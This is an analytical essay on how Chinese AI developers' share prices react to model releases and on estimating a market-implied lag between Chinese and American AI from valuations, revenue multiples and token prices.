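A release can narrow the gap and still lower the developer's share price if investors had expected more. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, and Goldman Sachs called the model another major leap for Chinese AI. On August 18, Z.ai's shares were down almost 17 percent by midday and MiniMax's were down 12 percent. According to 吕's August article, investors had hoped for a much larger flagship model. They also had less and less reason to pay extra for Z.ai and MiniMax as the only listed Chinese model developers, since Moonshot and others were preparing to go public.

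The July losses lasted longer than Nvidia's had in 2025. Z.ai's market value on July 20 implies a share price of roughly HK$900. The price recovered to at least HK$1,200 by August 17, still well below its level before K3, and then fell to HK$793 by September 11. By then, the effect of K3 was hard to separate from the effects of disappointing results and several newer models.

### When American releases widened the gap

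If investors valued Z.ai and MiniMax by China's distance from the frontier, a strong American release should lower their share prices. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) appeared at 2 p.m. in New York, 2 a.m. the next day in Hong Kong. In the Hong Kong session that followed, the Hang Seng Tech index of technology stocks rose 2.27 percent. 钛媒体's *港股收评* lists the day's notable movers, including stocks that fell 8 and 9 percent, but it mentions neither Z.ai nor MiniMax, so a large drop in either is unlikely.

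Both fell sharply in the following week. On September 8, Z.ai lost more than 10 percent and MiniMax more than 5 percent (杜, 2026, *港股齐跌，恒生科技跌超1.6%！*). Z.ai lost another 10 percent or more on September 10 (第一财经, 2026, *港股收盘｜恒指跌1.27% 智谱跌超10%*). Investors may have needed a few days to judge Astra, but the longer the delay, the more other explanations are possible. The Hang Seng Tech index also fell on both days, but only by about 2 percent.

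News that the gap might narrow didn't lift Chinese AI stocks either. On September 13, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress at the frontier, which would give followers time to catch up. Z.ai fell more than 10 percent during trading the next day. It had just announced a sale of new shares at a discount of almost 10 percent, which could account for nearly the whole fall. But MiniMax, which had no such sale that day, was down more than 6 percent, and chip stocks in Japan and South Korea also fell. Investors seem to have been more worried about slower growth for the whole industry than pleased that China might catch up.

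The release of Claude Fable 5.2 is a cleaner test because the model's jump on the ECI was so large. It was released on November 9, and Hong Kong's first full trading session afterward was on November 10.

| Session in November | Hang Seng Tech | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1% | +11% | +10% |
| 11 | −1.4% | Up | Up |
| 13 | −3.0% | −10% | −8% |
| 16 | −0.3% | −13% | −18% |
| 18 | −0.6% | +9% | +4% |

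Both developers' shares jumped rather than fell. With a *β* of 1, Z.ai's abnormal return on November 10 was about +10 percent. But companies that don't make language models rose too, including the optical-equipment maker Zhongji Innolight, which gained almost 9 percent, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指涨0.44% 半导体、光模块板块涨幅居前* (2026). Investors had also heard that Anthropic might start presenting its share offering to buyers that week, which 东方财富网's *港股人工智能概念集体走强，Anthropic最快本周启动IPO路演* (2026) reported alongside the rally. A successful offering could raise the value of AI companies regardless of which country is ahead.

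Z.ai and MiniMax rose again on November 11 while the index fell (东方财富网, *港股收评*, 2026). The gains were gone by November 13, when Z.ai reached its lowest point since the autumn sell-off began. *港股持续低迷 恒科跌超3% 智谱又创新低了！* (曾, 2026) reports that low and links the day's losses in related stocks to a slump in AI shares abroad. The falls on November 16 were larger still, though the index barely moved (金融界, *港股收评*, 2026). Comparing prices on November 9 and 16 suggests that Fable 5.2 hurt the Chinese developers, while the first day alone suggests that it helped them.

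Both readings treat ordinary swings as meaningful. Z.ai lost nearly 8 percent on November 3 while the index rose, according to 东方财富网's *港股收评* (2026). It gained more than 9 percent on November 18, as 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌0.91% 智谱涨超9%* (2026) reported, and almost 20 percent on November 27. It moved by nearly 8 percent or more in at least six of the 19 sessions from November 3 to 27, or about a third, which would fit normally distributed daily moves with a standard deviation of 8 percent. On that assumption, an abnormal return of at least 10 percent in either direction would occur by chance on about one day in five. The 28 percent fall after Kimi K3 was far outside the usual range.

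Averaging the reactions to several American releases would be more informative than using Fable 5.2 alone. Seven American models have set ECI records since Z.ai went public in January. With a daily standard deviation of 8 percent, the average of seven abnormal returns has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so only an average reaction of roughly 6 percent or more would be distinguishable from normal daily variation.

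## How investors turn a lead into a valuation, and what lag a price implies

Daily share prices are too noisy to show how much investors care about the gap. Another approach is to start with investors' valuation of a leading developer and calculate how long its lead would have to be to justify that valuation. This market-implied lag depends on how the lead is assumed to make money.

Customers whose work needs the best model have to buy it from the leader until a cheaper rival catches up. The leader can therefore charge them more than it costs to serve them and keep the difference as profit. Investors then estimate what all its future profits are worth today. De Palmas (2026) writes in *Could Open-Source AI Challenge the Valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic?* that investors accepted extraordinary valuations because they assumed a technological lead would bring lasting pricing power.

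The period that matters to these investors is the forward lag, not the backward lag that most published estimates give.

### From months to dollars

A simple formula connects the lead to the developer's value:

*V* = *m* × *R* × *s*(*T*) / (*r* − *g*)

*R* is what customers will spend on AI models in the coming year, and *s*(*T*) is the share of that demand that only a model with a lead of *T* months can serve. The margin *m* is the fraction of revenue that is profit. The discount rate *r* is the yearly return that investors require, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of profit. The formula assumes that this growth continues forever, and it works only if *r* is greater than *g*.

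Suppose *R* is $100 billion, half of it requires the leader's model, and the leader keeps 30 percent of that half as profit, or $15 billion a year. With a discount rate of 12 percent and growth of 3 percent, the company is worth 15 / 0.09, or $167 billion. If the follower gets closer and the share of *R* that requires the leader's model falls from 50 to 30 percent, the value drops to $100 billion. If that share stays at 50 percent but growth is 6 percent instead of 3, the value rises to $250 billion. An investor's guess about growth can therefore affect the valuation more than a large change in the lead.

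The price premium enters the formula through the profit margin. If a task costs 70 cents to run and several developers can do it, competition pushes the price toward 70 cents. A developer with no equal rival might charge a dollar, 43 percent more, and keep 30 cents of it. The formula gives the leader no profit on work that a cheaper model can do. It also holds the margin fixed, although customers who expect an alternative within weeks can probably bargain for a lower price.

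### What Anthropic's price requires

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Four such quarters would yield $3.9 billion in profit. At the same 12 percent discount rate and 3 percent annual growth as before, that profit is worth $43 billion, less than 5 percent of the valuation. Investors were paying almost entirely for faster growth, so they needed Anthropic to keep some advantage for years.

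In *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the data company PitchBook, calculated how much the company would have to grow to justify a $965 billion valuation. Using the same discount rate and assuming 3 percent growth after 2030, Rolfes found that Anthropic would need $120 to $135 billion of free cash flow (cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment) in 2030. If 30 to 35 percent of revenue becomes free cash flow, that requires revenue of $345 to $450 billion that year, seven to nine times the $50 billion a year it was approaching in June. Rolfes' base case has revenue of only $250 to $350 billion, which would make the company worth $550 to $875 billion.

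Revenue on that scale doesn't guarantee positive cash flow. OpenAI expects its yearly revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report cited in 钛媒体's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？*. It still expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in over those five years.

### Running the formula backward

Nobody appears to have published a market-implied lag in months. Rolfes derives only the revenue that the price requires. Most other attempts describe in words what prices imply. In 2025, for instance, The Wire China wrote that "the markets are betting that the United States will prevail," citing Nvidia's value of $4 trillion and Microsoft's of $3.7 trillion. Those valuations might show that investors expected American companies to earn a lot, but they don't show whether investors assumed a lead of three months or three years.

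The formula can give the revenue a price implies, but only with more assumptions. At a required return of 12 percent, a valuation of $965 billion in 2026 must grow to about $1,518 billion by 2030. Multiplying that by *r* − *g*, or 0.09, gives a yearly profit of $137 billion. At a 30 percent margin, that profit requires $456 billion of revenue, close to the top of Rolfes' range.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that customers spend $910 billion on AI models in 2030 and that Anthropic gets all the work that only a leading model can do. That work must then make up half of all spending, so *s*(*T*) = 0.5. The last step is to find the lead that produces this share, and no one has measured how the share depends on the lead. Here are two guesses:

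- **Fast curve:** *s*(*T*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*T*/6</sup>. Many customers pay for even a small advantage, perhaps because they compete with one another or lose a lot from each mistake.
- **Slow curve:** *s*(*T*) = *T*² / (*T*² + 18²). Most work is easy enough for both models, so a lead of a few months is worth little.

| Lead | Share on the fast curve | Share on the slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 3% |
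| 6 months | 63% | 10% |
| 12 months | 86% | 31% |
| 18 months | 95% | 50% |
| 24 months | 98% | 64% |

The fast curve reaches 50 percent at 4.2 months and the slow one at 18. Depending on the curve, the same price therefore implies a lag either close to Kimi K3's on the ECI or more than three times as long. Both curves are plausible, and the price can't be used to choose between them.

The other inputs matter too. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

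| Assumption | Share required | Implied lag, fast curve | Implied lag, slow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 4.2 months | 18 months |
| Discount rate of 10% instead of 12% | 36% | 2.7 months | 14 months |
| Margin of 35% instead of 30% | 43% | 3.4 months | 16 months |
| Spending of $600 billion instead of $910 billion | 76% | 8.5 months | 32 months |

The most generous assumption is that Anthropic has the leading position to itself. If OpenAI took half of the work that needs a leading model, Anthropic could earn its $456 billion only if all spending went to such work, and no lead would be long enough to make that happen.

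Changes in price are no easier to interpret. After Kimi K3's launch, the broker IG's contracts on Anthropic's value fell 13 percent. If K3 was the only cause and only the expected lead changed, that fall would shorten the implied lag by about three weeks on the fast curve and by more than two months on the slow one. Since the formula assumes the lead stays constant forever, the implied lag would be a kind of long-run average. Investors could learn that China is only weeks behind today and still expect an average lead of a year, or the reverse.

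### Reading a lag from product prices

The prices that customers pay offer another route, though this one too is only an illustration. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose that the follower sells an old frontier ability at today's lower cost. Its price is then the frontier price divided by 13<sup>*L*/12</sup>, where *L* is the lag in months. Solving for the lag gives

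*L* = 12 × ln(frontier price / follower price) / ln 13

Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 costs $50. The ratio is 3.3, which gives a lag of 5.6 months. K3's measured lag on the ECI was 4.4 to 5.3 months at launch, so the method seems to work nicely. But it needs several things to be true:

- The older frontier model that K3 matches also sold for about $50 when it was new.
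- Moonshot and Anthropic earn the same margin and pay the same for chips and electricity.
- Both models use the same number of tokens to finish a job.
- The 13-fold rate holds for the work in question. At a five-fold rate, the lag would be 9 months.

The assumption about margins is probably wrong. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) gives estimated gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service) of about 65 percent for Anthropic and 26 percent for Z.ai. If those margins applied to Fable 5 and K3, a million output tokens would cost Anthropic $17.50 and Moonshot $11.10 to produce, and the implied lag would fall to 2.1 months. Cheaper electricity could explain part of the remaining cost difference, since MacroMicro, an economic research service, puts power prices in western China's computing hubs 40 to 60 percent below American ones.

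Cost per task accounts for the differences in token use. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports that most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, compared with $2 to $4 for the most powerful Claude models. In AISI's simulated attack on a network, a run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

| Comparison | Price ratio | Implied lag, months |
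|---|---|---|
| K3 and Fable 5, price per output token | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| K3 and Fable 5, estimated cost per output token | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Standard task, $0.50 and $2 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Standard task, $0.04 and $4 | 100 | 21.5 |
| Simulated attack, V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 | 71 | 20 |

The method can fail badly. In the last row, it puts V4 Pro 20 months behind a model that V4 Pro matched on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, because V4 Pro is cheap for reasons other than age.

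Price cuts also change the implied lag when the models stay the same. *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (腾讯新闻, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought out GPT-6 at half its earlier price in September. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. In the formula, a 40 percent cut on the American side shortens China's lag by 2.4 months. But if the leader cuts its prices because it has become more efficient, China has, if anything, fallen further behind.

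### Do investors pay less for a follower?

Investors often compare companies by revenue multiple, which is a company's value divided by its annualized revenue (usually the latest month's revenue times twelve). In September 2026, followers had higher multiples than the leader, although one might expect the lag to make investors pay less for a dollar of a follower's revenue. The research firm Rhodium Group calculated the multiples for a study of how Chinese AI companies raise money, and 凤凰网 reported the results.

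| Company | Rhodium's multiple | Gross margin | Value per dollar of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 163 | 45% | $362 |
| Moonshot | 50 | – | – |
| Z.ai | 46 | 26% | $177 |
| OpenAI | 34 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 21 | 65% | $32 |

Investors paid nearly eight times as much per dollar of revenue for DeepSeek as for Anthropic. The last column divides each revenue multiple by the company's gross margin, which widens the gap because Chinese developers keep less of each dollar of revenue as gross profit.

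Rhodium's multiples of 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic match the older figures in Rolfes' June note, which has OpenAI at $852 billion on revenue of $25 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion on $47 billion. They don't fit the revenues Rhodium published alongside them, which China Money Network lists as $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. At those revenues, each company would have to be worth about $1.36 trillion. If the multiples came from the older figures, the comparison sets American figures from the spring against Chinese figures from the summer. Dividing the spring valuations by Rhodium's newer revenues gives multiples of 21 for OpenAI and 15 for Anthropic, which makes the Chinese companies look even more expensive.

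Newer figures change the picture again:

- **DeepSeek** was seeking a valuation of about $74 billion in late September, when its annualized revenue had reached about $1 billion, as 钛媒体 reported. The multiple would be 74, less than half of Rhodium's.
- **Anthropic** had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the $2 trillion that some investors expected for its stock market listing, the multiple would be 30. That was only an expectation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the listing, left the share price blank.
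- **Z.ai** shares fell from around HK$1,200 in mid-August to about HK$350 on November 27. If Rhodium used a price near the August one, and revenue and the number of shares stayed the same, the multiple fell from 46 to about 13.

Z.ai's multiple probably went from higher than either American company's to lower than both within three months. China's measured lag did not change by a comparable amount in that time, so something else must drive these multiples.

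#### What moves the multiples

Growth from a small base explains much of why these multiples are high. A multiple divides a valuation that depends on the next decade by revenue annualized from a single month, so it is high when investors expect revenue to grow many times over. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $30 billion in June, or 150 times its annualized revenue of $200 million in April, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants a $30bn valuation six months after being worth $4bn* (2026). By August its valuation had risen by two thirds to $50 billion, but its revenue had reached about $1 billion, so the multiple had fallen to about 50.

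*Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026) put OpenAI's multiple at 42 and Anthropic's at 27 in February. Anthropic's fell to about 21 by June, even though its valuation had risen from $380 billion to $965 billion. An investor who expects DeepSeek's revenue to grow eight times as much as Anthropic's over the next few years is paying about the same for a dollar of future revenue from either company.

A shortage of shares can raise the multiple of a listed company, as it did for Z.ai before July. State support may do the same for an unlisted one. The Next Web reports that a state fund for the chip industry joined DeepSeek's first funding round, alongside Tencent and Alibaba, and such a fund may have goals besides financial return. State support may not raise other labs' multiples much, though. State-backed funds supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but Rhodium Group,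 in *Examining China's AI Financing*, expects the state to keep concentrating on chips rather than on frontier labs.

Relying on home demand can help or hurt a Chinese developer. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that Washington might restrict American AI companies' dealings with China, and that Beijing might respond by limiting access to American models. If the Chinese market were closed, a Chinese developer would need to beat only its domestic rivals, and the American lead would hardly affect its sales. But Yap points out that Chinese business software companies sell mainly at home, which limits how much they can earn.

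Some buyers outside China avoid Chinese models regardless of quality. MacroMicro writes that open-weight Chinese models have trouble meeting Western companies' requirements for security certificates, data protection and guaranteed service. This avoidance should lower a Chinese developer's multiple for reasons that have little to do with the lag.

A model with open weights can also be popular without earning its developer much. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, outside hosts handled about 75 percent of the traffic for Z.ai's GLM-5 on one day in September, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*. Such hosts usually pay the developer nothing. Moonshot has been negotiating with cloud companies for a share of up to 30 percent. An investor who expects such deals to succeed will accept a high multiple,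 because the developer would then be paid for demand that, in large part, already exists.

Multiples differ for similar reasons among American companies. In *AI at Discount*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in May that Anthropic was worth 17 times its expected revenue for the next year and the software company Palantir 49 times, though Anthropic was growing almost three times as fast. Tunguz attributes the discount to Anthropic's need for capital, uncertain profits, unpredictable growth and political risk, none of which is a lag behind Palantir.

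### What developers tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their risks, so their filings may show how they see the gap. Analysts' published accounts of Anthropic's filing include no forecast of when a rival will catch up. Zhou lists a warning that stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster.

Anthropic's central plan is "closing the loop," which means using its models to build better models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic hopes that a lead in AI research will help it pull further ahead, so the formula's *T* would not stay constant. An investor who believes this could justify a high price even if the lead today is only a few months.

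The filing also helps show how quickly losing its lead would cost Anthropic money. About 83 percent of its 2025 revenue came from usage-based billing, according to 虎嗅网, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its large customers have no long-term contracts, according to 腾讯新闻. Those customers can use Claude less or stop using it without breaking any agreement. Two customers, reportedly Amazon and Google, supplied almost a quarter of last year's revenue.

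So far, most customers have stayed and increased their spending, though nothing obliged them to. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900 percent, meaning they were spending about nine times as much.

Staying close behind the frontier is expensive for the Chinese developers. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's article on Chinese valuations. Z.ai's revenue grew by 404 percent over the same period, but it still lost more than 2 billion yuan, according to MacroMicro. Investors in both companies are betting that spending will stop growing faster than sales, or that closing the gap will let the companies charge more.

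Risk warnings deserve some caution as evidence, because lawyers write them partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz describes most of the text in such filings as repetitive boilerplate. A warning that rivals may catch up also doesn't give a date or a probability.

### Is a short lead worth paying for?

Some investors think the premium will disappear even if the United States stays ahead, because most work doesn't need the best model. One told Axios in July that open-source models would eventually handle 95 percent of businesses' queries and the other 5 percent might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same article, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces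 AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Prices have fallen, as this view predicts. The price businesses actually paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 by the autumn, according to 腾讯新闻, and Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at 20 percent less than its predecessor.

But frontier models could receive 5 percent of queries and earn much more than 5 percent of revenue. MacroMicro reports that Anthropic handled about 12 percent of the tokens and received about half of the money on the AI Gateway, a service from the web company Vercel that sends requests to different developers' models. Anthropic's customers therefore paid about 7.3 times as much per token as other developers' customers. If 5 percent of equally long queries went to frontier models at that ratio, those models would collect 28 percent of all spending. At Krikorian's ratio of 50, they would collect 72 percent, so the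 investor's forecast could be right about usage even if most of the money went to frontier models.

This calculation's weakness is that it takes the price ratio as given, when customers pay 50 times as much only while they believe the cheap model would fail. Vercel's users are also mostly software developers, whose queries are harder than the average business user's.

Falling prices may also increase total spending. MacroMicro found that usage-weighted token prices had dropped about 40 percent since late June, while AI spending per employee at companies that use AI heavily rose by almost 50 percent in July alone. If so, a shorter lag would lower *s*(*T*) and the margin in the formula but raise *R*, and the leader could have a smaller share of a much bigger market.

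The best evidence on how fast customers switch comes from two American companies. Developers on OpenRouter had spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks in a row. In the week of September 7 to 13, just after GPT-6 Astra's release, they spent more on OpenAI's, according to 腾讯新闻. A developer can switch by changing a few lines of configuration, but large companies have to repeat security reviews and rebuild workflows. Among the American businesses that the corporate card company Ramp tracks, 43.8 percent were still paying Anthropic and 39.8 percent OpenAI.

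Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent from the first quarter to the second and by 45 percent from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with its rivals', and also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in those months. If quality was the main cause, a small difference between models affected a lot of revenue within a single quarter. That fits the fast curve better than the slow one, at least for developers. But prices changed along with quality, so we can't tell from this episode how many developers would have left for a model that was equally good but no cheaper.

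Rolfes thinks the difficulty of switching protects Anthropic, rather than its lead on tests. Rolfes estimates that such leads have a half-life of 6 to 12 months. The difficulty of switching lasts longer, because large customers have built Claude into the systems they use to write and check software. If Rolfes is right, China could catch up and Anthropic would still keep many of its customers for a while. Its valuation would then depend on how long they stay, and a lag calculated from that valuation would overstate how far behind China is.

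Cheaper models also catch up on the hardest work. Evli, a Finnish asset manager, observes that models behind the leading edge keep taking a larger share of the market and pushing the most advanced ones toward harder work. A task that only Fable 5 could do in June may be routine for an open-weight model by winter. The leaders can keep their premium only if customers find new tasks beyond the cheaper models at least as fast as those models master the old ones. The growth in spending suggests that customers have done so up to now.

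The price a leader can charge depends on the nearest cheap substitute, which can come from any country. Nvidia, for example, can afford to give away strong open models because its main business is selling chips, as Rolfes says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, and that could force Anthropic to lower its prices. If an American company provided the substitute, the leader's premium could vanish while China remained a year behind.
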